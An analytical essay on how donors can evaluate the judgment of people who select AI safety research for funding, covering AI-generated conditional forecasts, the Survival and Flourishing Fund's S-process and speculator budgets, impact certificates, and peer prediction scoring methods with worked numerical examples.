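To decide whether to fund a project, a selector needs to know what will happen with the money and without it. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, published forecasts of this kind for 18 AI safety proposals. The post's writer disclosed being an employee and invited donors to try the tool, so the company had a commercial interest in making such forecasts look useful.

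Simply comparing the success rates of funded and unfunded projects would be misleading, because donors choose projects they expect to succeed. Suppose a grant raises a strong group's chance of success from 40 to 50 percent and a weak group's from 5 to 15 percent, a gain of 10 points in each case. If 80 percent of funded groups are strong but only 20 percent of unfunded groups are, the success rates will be 43 and 12 percent, a gap about three times the real effect. FutureSearch therefore had its tool forecast how the donor's decision to give nothing, part of the request or the full request would affect each project's success.

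The outcome had to be checkable within a few years, so FutureSearch chose adoption by an outside actor by the end of 2028. Adoption means that a named person or organisation takes a costly, publicly documented step that relies on the project's new work. FutureSearch reasoned that donors care more about a project's impact than about whether it delivers what it promised, but that impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it. Adoption is a proxy that at least shows somebody found the work valuable. It also let FutureSearch ask roughly the same question about most of the proposals, though it left out some that the question didn't suit, such as community spaces. Adoption is probably also a poor measure for theoretical research whose results would take more than two years to become useful.

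For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the outcome was that two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document using its tools in official evaluations. The tool gave this a 21 percent chance without the donation, 25 percent with $500,000 and 31 percent with the full $1.96 million. The 21 percent allows for other donors stepping in, so the difference is an estimate of counterfactual impact:

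0.31 − 0.21 = 0.10.

At that rate, a donor would pay about $20 million for each additional success ($1.96 million ÷ 0.10). A partial grant looks like better value, because the first $500,000 adds 8 percentage points per million dollars and the rest adds about 4. For AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, $50,000 also adds 10 points, or one additional success per $500,000. But its test for success was much easier to meet, requiring only that any recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs. FutureSearch also warns against treating the list as a ranking.

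To decide whether to give, the donor also has to estimate how much more valuable the research would be if the companies or institutes adopted it. If money matters only through adoption, the expected gain is

0.10 × (value if adopted − value if not adopted).

The donation is worth making if the difference in brackets exceeds about $20 million. In 2028 anyone will be able to check whether adoption happened, and a selector could build up a record on such questions. That record would not test the selector's long-range judgment of how much adoption is worth.

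The record of FutureSearch's tool raises a similar question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. In the latest contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, the professionals' lead was too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These results are good evidence that AI can forecast events, but weaker evidence that it can tell how much a donation would change them. The tool read an average of 39 pages per proposal and did not contact the applicants.

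Nobody can check the difference a donation makes, because the donor either gives the money or doesn't. Suppose Tom agrees with the tool that Transluce's chance would rise from 21 to 31 percent, while Mara thinks it would rise only from 30 to 31. If the donor gives the money, Tom and Mara will get the same score whatever happens, although Tom thinks the donation adds ten times as much as Mara does. If the donor keeps the money, an evaluator can compare their forecasts of 21 and 30 percent but will never learn what the money would have done.

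A funder could estimate how much funding raises the success rate of projects, on average, by choosing at random which ones to fund. If the true success rates were 31 percent with funding and 21 percent without it, the funder would need about 300 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

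## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: budgets that depend on a later panel

A funder that cannot wait ten years for results can ask a second group to evaluate a selector's choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this as part of its normal grantmaking. About 40 people make quick grants from individual budgets, a panel later estimates how valuable those grants are, and each person's budget rises or falls accordingly. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, used its forecasting scores mainly as private feedback.

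### The S-process

The panel follows a procedure called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Panel members, called recommenders, estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. The first $50,000 might let a research group hire somebody, while another $50,000 after the first $1 million might change little, so a recommender's estimates for an applicant usually fall as the grant grows.

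Software then turns the curves into grants. It takes the recommenders in turn and assigns some money to whichever applicant ranks highest on that person's curves at that point (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders review the result, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves until the last meeting. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and main donor, enters similar curves for how much to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

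Taking turns gives an enthusiastic minority more influence than averaging would. Suppose Ines thinks the first dollar to a small theory group is worth 10 and the first dollar to a training programme is worth 4. Tom and Mara both put the theory group at 0 and the training programme at 5. The training programme has the higher average, 4.7 against 3.3, but Ines's share goes to the theory group until its next dollar is worth less to her than the training programme's. The fund intends this because it would rather back projects that at least one recommender is excited about than projects everyone finds acceptable. In 2025 an artificial recommender that averaged everybody's curves allocated only about a tenth of the money.

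The curves contain more information than a list of grants. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund reran the software with larger budgets. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 if the donor had added $5 million to the round, and another $1.21 million if he had added $15 million.

### Alice and the Beta Institute

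A round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for some applicants, so in 2022 the fund began giving individual budgets to people it now calls speculators. Its page *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reported about 40 speculators in February 2025, with roughly $20 million between them. A speculator can approve a Speculation Grant alone, sometimes within a week of the request. If the panel later recommends a larger sum for the same organisation, the fund subtracts the early grant from that sum. If the panel recommends less, the organisation still keeps the early grant.

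The fund records each of these grants as an "impact future", which later settles as an addition to the speculator's budget. In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice has a budget of $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The budget is only an entry in a spreadsheet, and Alice never receives any money herself.

When the panel meets, the fund starts by working out what her grant was worth in "first dollars". The software counts the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round as worth $1, and every other dollar as worth a fraction of that. Suppose the value of money to the Beta Institute falls steadily from 76 cents for the first dollar to 56 cents for the fifty-thousandth. The average is 66 cents, so the $50,000 grant is worth 33,000 first dollars, which is the figure in the fund's example. If Alice also sits on the panel, the fund removes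 her ratings before this calculation, because she could otherwise raise her own budget by rating her grant highly.

Tallinn then chooses a total sum to add back to all the speculators' budgets. The fund divides this sum by the total first-dollar value of all their grants to get a multiplier, which is 3 in the example:

$33,000 × 3 = $99,000

$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With a multiplier of 1, the same grant would have left Alice with $183,000. She breaks even at a multiplier of about 1.5. A growing budget may only mean that Tallinn was generous that year, so an evaluator would have to compare Alice with the other speculators. If Tallinn adds back exactly what the speculators spent, a speculator's budget grows when her grants are worth more per dollar than the average Speculation Grant and shrinks when they are worth less. This is close to the definition of selection judgment,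 with the other speculators' choices as the alternative rule, but it uses the panel's estimate of the grants' value instead of their real value.

### Agreement with the panel

The panel makes its estimate early, when a new research project will have few results, although it can look at an established group's past work. Under the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, speculators could approve grants for the main round until 6 May, and the fund expected to announce the panel's recommendations in September. Speculators may wait until after the application deadline to see who else has applied, and those who do will judge much the same applications as the panel, a few months earlier. The budget therefore mostly measures how well a speculator agrees with the panel.

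There is a reasonable case for using this as a score. It takes little extra work, because the panel has to value the applicants anyway, and speculators find out within months how they did. Unlike Open Philanthropy's investigators, speculators do not score themselves, and the panel rates all the grants in a round on one scale. A dozen people discussing the applications will also probably notice some weaknesses that one person in a hurry missed.

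But agreement is weak evidence when both sides belong to the same community and are likely to make the same mistakes. Someone who thinks that community is wrong about alignment would learn little from their agreement. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's 12 recommenders, and five of those nine are also on the fund's list of speculators. Removing Alice's ratings does not remove the influence of what she said in the panel's discussions, and two speculators who both sit on the panel can still value each other's grants. Oliver Habryka is a speculator, helped design the software and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which the 2025 panel recommended $1.3 million. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and in at least one earlier round recommenders could not fund organisations with which they had a declared conflict of interest.

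The score also depends on who is on the panel. In 2025 the fund divided its recommenders into a main group of six and two groups of three, one giving special attention to freedom and the other to fairness. For the research organisation PIBBSS, the freedom group recommended $1,002,000, the main group $12,000 and the fairness group nothing. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because once one group has funded an organisation the others have less reason to add to it. But a panel without the three people in the freedom group might well have valued PIBBSS much less, and the speculator who backed it early would then have got less back.

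The panel also can't tell speculators much about the projects they passed over. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration, and more than 95 percent of the applications past panels evaluated had one. A recommender can add an application that no speculator funded, but this is rare. Range restriction therefore limits the panel as a measure of speculators, as it does other attempts to measure selectors. Recommenders also only have to skim each eligible application, so some valuations may rest on very little reading.

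Because speculators control who gets in, the size of a grant can be a poor measure of its counterfactual impact. PIBBSS received a $20,000 Speculation Grant before the panel recommended a total of $1,014,000. The formula gives the speculator the same credit whether or not other speculators would have funded PIBBSS. If none would have, the $20,000 may have made the whole sum possible. If several were willing, it only brought forward 2 percent of the money by a few months.

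### How the score can change what selectors choose

The fund tells speculators that the best way to increase their budgets is to make grants that the next panel will value highly. A speculator who follows this advice has to consider the panel's tastes as well as the research. Suppose Mara believes that a slow theoretical project is the best use of $50,000, but expects the panel to prefer a group with an impressive demonstration. Funding the theoretical project would reduce the money she can direct next year, even if it becomes clear in 2035 that she was right.

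The formula also rewards small grants to organisations that everyone already likes, since the first dollars to an applicant usually count most. Of the 82 organisations and projects in the 2025 announcement that had received Speculation Grants, 43 had received $40,000 or less. A small grant is also a sensible way to get the panel to consider an unfamiliar applicant, so this figure is not evidence of gaming the formula.

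A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's forum post about the programme raised a different worry. If the value of a grant cannot fall below zero, a speculator who wants a larger budget may be drawn to projects that could do great harm. Suppose 20 speculators each grant $50,000, and Tallinn adds back $1 million in total. If all the grants are equally good, each speculator gets $50,000. But suppose one speculator instead backs a project with a 10 percent chance of looking 100 times as good as the rest and a 90 percent chance of looking useless or harmful. If the gamble works, that grant makes up 84 percent of the total value and earns the speculator about $840,000. The expected gain is about $84,000, more than the $50,000 from a sound grant, even if the project does more harm than good on average.

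The fund's description of the formula does not mention negative values. The temptation is probably weaker in practice than in this example, because a panel that meets after a few months will rarely see such a big success, and because speculators have reputations to protect. But it would take only one speculator to make this mistake, since any of them can approve a grant that all the others think is dangerous.

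Speculators don't have to aim for a larger budget. According to the fund's page, Alice can spend some or all of her money on things the panel is unlikely to value. Some speculators seem to have done this from the start. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists $30,000 for the Eugene Math Circle and $13,000 for the Summer Science Program among the early grants, and warns that such grants may not match the fund's own long-term vision. A shrinking budget can therefore reflect principled disagreement with the panel as well as bad judgment.

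Over several rounds, however, people who disagree with the panel will lose influence whatever their motives. Suppose two speculators start with $200,000 each and spend everything in every round. One usually agrees with the panel and gets back $1.20 for each dollar, while the other gets back 80 cents. After five rounds the first will have about $498,000 and the second about $66,000. That is good if the panel is right about research, but it also leaves little money with the people best placed to notice the panel's mistakes.

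Habryka's newer platform, Lightcone Commons, gives selectors a more personal incentive. It launched in July 2026 with plans for a first round of about $20 million, and it uses the S-process to divide money from several donors. Evaluators receive 2 percent of what donors allocate to them, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. This gives evaluators a reason to please donors, just as speculators have a reason to please the panel. Donors can look at evaluators' records before deciding whom to follow, but Lightcone Commons acknowledges that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that are hard to game.

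### What the fund has published about budgets

The fund has released only totals for the speculators' budgets. In 2022, about 20 people shared roughly $4 million, an average of $200,000. In a later announcement, the total was about $10 million for a similar number of people. By February 2025, about 40 people had $20 million, an average of $500,000. These totals show that the programme grew, but they can't be used to judge whether speculators chose well, because Tallinn decides how much to add back.

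The fund does not appear to have published any individual's budget, and its announcements list early grants but not who made them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the same people do well round after round, which would be the first sign that the score measures something stable. The fund could publish how consistent individuals' results are across rounds without naming anyone.

The fund's announcements show some disagreements between speculators and panels. In 2025, seven Speculation Grants exceeded the panel's recommendations, by $590,000 in total. The largest gap was for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had already received $235,000 when the panel recommended $85,000. The other 75 Speculation Grants on the list were no larger than the panel's figure. That proportion is not a success rate, because the list leaves out organisations to which the panel gave nothing. The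 recommended amounts also differ from the first-dollar values that determine budgets.

An older disagreement shows why an early verdict may be wrong. In the second half of 2023, speculators had given $885,000 to the training programme MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel recommended $48,000, on top of about $298,000 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that had set its amounts first. Coefficient Giving now presents its own early support for MATS as a model success. If the panel's low figure carried over into the settlement, the speculators may have lost influence for a grant that other funders would be proud of. Or the panel may have thought well of MATS but expected it to find money elsewhere, which would be a good reason to place a low value on giving it more.

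The fund could test how informative early agreement is by asking a new panel to value the 2022 grants again, now that the grantees have had four years to produce something. If the two sets of valuations matched closely, donors would have more reason to trust the quick score.

### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funding postpones judgment until a project has results. Somebody pays for the project at the start, and a later funder pays for what it achieved. One version uses impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project. *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, by the prediction market company Manifold Markets, compares this to venture capital. Founders sell shares to investors who expect the project to succeed and hope to resell the shares later to a funder who values the results. An investor's profit then serves as a measure of how well they chose.

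Scott Alexander tested this with Manifold Markets in 2023 and reported the outcome in *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The organisers promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and investors put $33,220 into 18 of them. About six months later, five judges estimated what each project was worth, and the organisers offered to buy the certificates at the median estimate.

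At those prices, only one of the 18 projects made money for its investors. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three and the total value from $21,125 to $31,125. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The largest investment was $8,000 for a project to subsidise some real-money prediction markets. The project worked as planned, but the judges had not much wanted it. Alexander thought it "pretty damning" that the organisers disagreed with investors' choices overall, since the investors' task had been to predict what the organisers would value. Investors also knew roughly how little money was available, so some may have been donating more than trying to make a profit.

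Profits depended on price as much as on the quality of a project. The best investment was $300 for all the shares in a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The teacher had expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the course at $7,500, 25 times the purchase price. If the teacher had asked for $7,500 at the start, buying the shares would have earned nothing. Nobody bought shares in the *Base Rate Times*, a news site built around prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the organisers later judged it to be worth $6,000, more than all but one of the 18 funded projects. The investors were right to refuse his price, but an ordinary grantmaker could have funded the site at cost and got good value.

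The projects were hard to value even with results to look at. In one rough calculation, Alexander estimated the course's value at $100,000, assuming it would produce a few committed people, one of whom would donate a tenth of a lifetime's income and another of whom would have a useful career. He discounted this estimate heavily because such reasoning makes almost any educational project look better than everything else.

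An unfinished project was harder to value. Devansh Mehta was building a market for the impact of investigative journalism in India, and one judge valued his work at $50,000, though the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander had hoped that certificates would free the judges "from having to play prophet", but here they had to predict the project's future like any other grantmaker. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 at once and a later valuation of up to $10,000. Most alignment research would also be unfinished after six months, so judges would face the same difficulty.

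According to Manifund, Alexander and his judges gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects in his next round, in 2024, and offered the remaining applicants a place in an impact market. Investors therefore had a narrower choice than in the previous round and could show their skill only on projects that the judges had not funded directly. Manifund also required any winnings to stay in charity, so a successful investor, like a successful speculator, gained more money to give away.

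Manifund began as an attempt to create impact markets, but soon moved most of its effort to regranting. In *What happened to impact markets*, a 2026 essay, one of its founders concludes that small trials "didn't pan out". People with the judgment of a good early investor are scarce, and the arrangements took too much work for the sums involved. He still thinks impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. He also suggests that many charitable founders could get most of the benefits by setting up ordinary companies, whose shares early funders can buy and later funders can pay for. This would avoid the need for a new kind of certificate, but somebody would still have to decide what the research was worth. He says the final buyer will probably be God, or a future superintelligence that shares human aims.

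## Peer prediction: scoring judgments when no outcome is available

Even a retroactive funder has to decide what a piece of research was worth, which may mean guessing. Peer prediction methods avoid this by scoring a person's judgments against other people's reports. They are designed to reward people for studying a proposal carefully and reporting their honest opinion, even if nobody can check that opinion for twenty years.

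These methods need no outcomes, so a funder could avoid range restriction by using them on every proposal it receives, including those it rejects. It could also pay the judges immediately. This matters for work on catastrophic risks because, as Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, experts have little reason to care about rewards that would arrive after a catastrophe.

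### The original method

Paying judges for agreeing with each other would be the simplest approach, but it would give anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a method to avoid this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Its intended uses include product reviews and grant panels.

In their numerical example, applied here to proposals, half of all proposals are strong and half are weak. A judge forms a favourable impression of 85 percent of the strong ones and 45 percent of the weak ones. Suppose Ines forms an unfavourable impression of a proposal and so thinks it is probably weak. There is still a 54 percent chance that Tom, another judge, has a favourable impression. If the funder paid her for matching Tom, she would do better to lie and report a favourable impression.

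Under peer prediction, Ines reports only her impression, and the funder uses it to forecast Tom's report. If she reports "unfavourable", the forecast gives a 54 percent chance that Tom will report "favourable". If she reports "favourable", that chance is 71 percent. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to Tom's actual report, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better.

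| Ines reports | Score if Tom reports "favourable" | Score if Tom reports "unfavourable" | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfavourable" (honest) | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 | −0.69 |
| "Favourable" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 | −0.75 |

Ines does best by being honest if Tom is honest too. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, but there are others. If all the judges call every proposal "favourable" without reading it, each of them gets −0.34 every time, while honest judges average −0.63. A judge who gave a different verdict from the rest would get −0.62 for it. Miller and colleagues suggest making the judges fund each other's rewards, so that they cannot all gain by colluding, and pairing them at random after they report.

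The funder also has to know the 50, 85 and 45 percent figures, and the judges have to believe them. A website with many past ratings can estimate them, but a grant programme on a new subject has little history. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this requirement and the unwanted equilibria as the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice.

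### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also published in 2004, does not require the funder to know these figures. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts what share of the judges will give each possible answer. A judge who gives answer k receives

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ₖ is the share of judges who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and yⱼ is this judge's own prediction for answer j. The first term is the information score, which is positive if the judge's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The funder chooses its weight, α.

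Suppose four of ten judges say that a research agenda will prove valuable, and all ten had predicted that 25 percent would say so. The information scores are

ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for "yes" and ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 for "no".

Everyone made the same prediction, so everyone gets a prediction score of −0.05. With α equal to 1, the four get 0.42 each and the six get −0.28 each. The minority does better, which would not happen if the funder simply rewarded agreement.

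The method rewards surprisingly common answers because people can treat their own impressions as evidence of what others have seen. In the example from Miller and colleagues, a judge expects 71 percent of the others to be favourable if her own impression is favourable, and 54 percent if it is unfavourable. If the proposal is weak, only 45 percent of a large group will be favourable, but the group's average prediction will be about 61 percent. "Unfavourable", the right answer, will therefore be more common than predicted. Ines, who thinks the proposal is probably weak, can expect an information score of about 0.15 if she says so and −0.19 if she lies.

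This argument assumes that the panel is very large, that all judges start from the same beliefs, and that the other judges are honest. In a panel of ten, one judge can noticeably change the result. If one of the six had switched to "yes", the score for that answer would have risen from 0.47 to 0.69. Researchers have since developed versions for small groups. The assumption of shared starting beliefs is probably harder to satisfy in alignment, where people's views differ so much.

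### Scores based on many questions

Several later methods ask each judge about many proposals, so that the funder can learn from the answers how often people agree by chance.

In its simplest form, correlated agreement is the rate at which two judges agree about the same proposal minus the rate at which their answers match when they are about different proposals. In the same example, two honest judges would agree on 62.5 percent of proposals, and their answers about different proposals would match 54.5 percent of the time, so they would score 0.08. Two judges who always say "favourable" match every time in both comparisons and score zero. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains this as paying judges for the information their answers share, which distorting an honest answer can only reduce.

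*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) introduces a measure called determinant-based mutual information. For yes-or-no questions, the funder counts how often two judges gave each combination of answers and calculates

D = (both yes × both no) − (only Ines yes × only Tom yes).

Suppose that out of ten proposals, Ines and Tom both like four and both dislike three, Ines alone likes one, and Tom alone likes two. Then D is 4 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 10. If Ines had said yes to everything, D would be zero. The funder calculates D for two separate batches of questions and multiplies the results. If Ines tossed a coin for half her answers, her expected score would fall to a quarter of what she would get by answering honestly. Honesty is her best strategy whatever Tom does, although she would do equally well by reversing every answer. The method works in principle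 with as few as four questions, but the funder would learn very little about a selector from so few answers.

Surrogate scoring rules aim to recover the score that a judge would have received if the funder knew the truth. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, treat another judge's answer as a noisy copy of the truth and correct for the noise. Let e₁ be the chance that this other judge dislikes a strong proposal and e₀ the chance that they like a weak one. Let S₁ and S₀ be the squared errors that a forecast would earn if the proposal were strong or weak. The corrected score is

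[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the other judge likes the proposal, and

[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if not.

Suppose Mara gives a proposal an 80 percent chance of being strong, so S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64. With the error rates used above (0.15 and 0.45), she gets −0.185 if the other judge likes it and 1.315 if not. If the proposal is strong, her average score will be

0.85 × (−0.185) + 0.15 × 1.315 = 0.04,

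which is exactly her true squared error. If it is weak, the average is 0.64, which is also correct. Any single score can be far off, so the funder needs many proposals.

The funder can estimate the error rates by giving each proposal to three judges and comparing their answers, provided it also knows whether strong or weak proposals are more common. But the calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent among proposals of the same true quality, and that each judge is equally reliable on every proposal. Methods based on many questions usually treat the questions as interchangeable too. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes the standard model, in which every pair of impressions is an independent draw from the same distribution. That assumption is more plausible for thousands of film reviews than for a mixture of mathematical theory and experiments on language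 models.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate, and each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group. Those who come closest earn the most. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

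They could also all be lazy. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same number. They could agree on zero without any work, on 100 million after a quick search or on 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same number, they have to do it too to win the prize.

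Private knowledge is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article can expect to score better by ignoring it if the other group will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent. This seems right for published articles but less so for insights that only a few specialists would understand, and such insights may be what makes someone unusually good at choosing research.

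The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar topics a few weeks ahead. They offered prizes to one group for accuracy and to another for closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. A control group knew that its forecasts would not be scored. The table shows the typical error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so more negative numbers mean smaller errors.

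| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on actual outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People trying to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those trying to match reality, but did slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of their forecasts, including the extremes they thought unlikely. Both groups clearly beat the control group.

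However, Lehmann points out that this was not quite a test of two groups predicting each other. The superforecasters were trying to predict actual outcomes, which gave the participants a reference point tied to reality, whereas two panels judging alignment research would have only each other's judgments to go on.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some of their estimates agreed with later research, such as their estimate that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do relatively little. But they expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single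 policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

### Finding the best forecasters without the answers

A donor judging selectors wants to know whether peer prediction makes people more honest, and also whether it can identify those with good judgment. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) tested this on 14 sets of human forecasts about questions with known answers. They scored forecasters by comparing their forecasts with each other's, then averaged the forecasts of those who ranked highest, usually the top tenth. These averages were more accurate overall than four standard ways of combining everybody's forecasts. The five scores they tried, including correlated agreement, the determinant measure and surrogate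 scoring, did not differ significantly in how much they improved accuracy. Liu and Chen also found, on seven sets of judgments, that surrogate scores ranked people much as scores based on the true answers did.

This is good evidence that peer prediction can pick out accurate people on questions where the crowd knows something and its errors partly cancel out. It would be more relevant to alignment if the questions had been about the value of research.

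*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a closer case, in which the organisers asked people to forecast whether published findings would hold up if other scientists repeated the studies. Most of the findings would never be retested, so the organisers used surrogate scoring to reward forecasts about those findings. They acknowledged that without the true answers they could say little about whether they had found the best experts.

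The evidence that peer prediction makes people answer honestly is weaker. Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and concluded that nobody can yet recommend them for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is "sparse and weak". Lehmann mainly blames their complexity, since an incentive cannot influence people who do not understand it. Reciprocal scoring has an advantage here because organisers can explain it in a sentence.

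Lehmann's framework also assumes that judges care only about their reward, not what the funder does with their answers. Alignment researchers care a lot about which research gets funded. Miller and colleagues suggest making the reward large enough to outweigh such interests, but a few thousand dollars may not sway someone who believes that a neglected agenda could prevent a catastrophe.

### Judges who share a wrong cue

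Peer prediction can fail even when all the judges are honest and work hard, because they can make the same mistake. Suppose half of all research agendas are valuable, and most judges go by whether an agenda has produced an impressive demonstration. Half of the agendas have produced one, but in this example demonstrations are unrelated to long-term value. Each of these judges is right about whether an agenda has produced an impressive demonstration 90 percent of the time. Mara ignores demonstrations and recognises valuable agendas 90 percent of the time. A funder pairs each judge with a typical judge and scores them using correlated agreement.

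| | Agrees on the same agenda | Matches on different agendas | Score | Correct about value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | 50% |
| Mara | 50% | 50% | 0 | 90% |

The typical judges are no better than a coin toss at judging the value of research, but they get high scores because they agree so often. Mara gets nothing, although she is nearly always right. The determinant measure would also give her zero on average, and the typical judges' agreement would count as accuracy under surrogate scoring. Mara also has no reason to be honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that when a judge's impressions have no connection to the reports used to score them, always giving the same answer does at least as well as telling the truth.

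The Bayesian truth serum protects some dissenters, such as the four judges in the earlier example, but not all. If only one of the ten had said "yes" and the predicted share had still been 25 percent, that judge's information score would have been ln(0.10 / 0.25) = −0.92, even if the agenda later proved valuable. The score would have been zero if everyone had predicted 10 percent. A dissenter therefore gets a negative information score when the group overestimates how many people share the dissenting view.

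The COVID-19 study shows how forecasters can share an error. Their combined median estimate for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The policy rankings may still have been sound, since the teams could have been right about the effects of policies while underestimating the epidemic. But the teams had all read much the same models, studies and news reports, so keeping them apart did not make their errors independent. Alignment researchers also read the same papers and forums, and many know each other.

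Judges who know each other well may also report what they expect the others to think. Miller and colleagues compare this to yes-men, who know both their own opinion and what the boss wants to hear. Someone who has sat on several grant panels with the same people could score very well this way without being good at recognising valuable research.

### Replies to the problem of shared error

One remedy is to include some questions with known answers without telling the judges which they are. Suppose the funder already knows the value of 20 of the agendas in the example. Mara would get about 18 of them right, and a typical judge about 10. A judge who guessed would do as well as Mara about once in 5,000 attempts. Lehmann notes that even a small chance of checking an answer can keep people honest if the reward is large enough. If the funder expects to check one question in 20, it can pay 20 times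 as much for the ones it checks.

Suitable questions are hard to find. A funder could ask judges whether an experiment will replicate or whether a technique will still work on a larger model, and learn the answer within a year or two. This would expose careless or badly informed judges. But an impressive demonstration may be a good sign that a technique will work next year and no guide to its value in ten years, in which case the typical judges would pass the test.

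A funder could also recruit judges from different schools of thought. If half the judges in the example thought like Mara, both types of judge would score 0.16 on average. The funder would then see that judges agreed within each group but not across groups. It would know that agreement within a group was weak evidence of accuracy, but it still wouldn't know which group was right.

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) proves a related result about sensors that measure carbon in soil. If moisture affects all the sensors in the same way, no one can tell from the readings alone whether a sample was manipulated or really contains more carbon. The sensors have to differ in how they respond. The same probably applies to judges, so ten judges trained in the same research group may be less useful than three who would be misled by different things.

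Karger and colleagues describe a variant that uses disagreement more directly. Another team identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would predict. Similarly, a funder could ask selectors to predict how specialists in AI control, interpretability and alignment theory would each rate a proposal. A selector who could not predict the theorists' ratings would probably not understand their objections well. Accurate predictions would show that the selector knew the field well, but the selector could still back the wrong school.

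Early judgments can also be scored against later ones by people who know more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people make forecasts in turn, with some chance that the market closes after each one. The organisers then pay nearly all the forecasters according to how close they came to the final forecast, whose author has seen the earlier ones. An alignment funder could similarly score judgments from 2026 against those of a new panel in 2030, which would have four more years of results to look at. But if the panel's members still relied on the same wrong cue, Mara would lose again.

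### Use by funders

Open Philanthropy was one of two funders of the reciprocal scoring study. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for questions about existential risk, including how much particular measures would reduce it. People who select alignment research have to make similar judgments.

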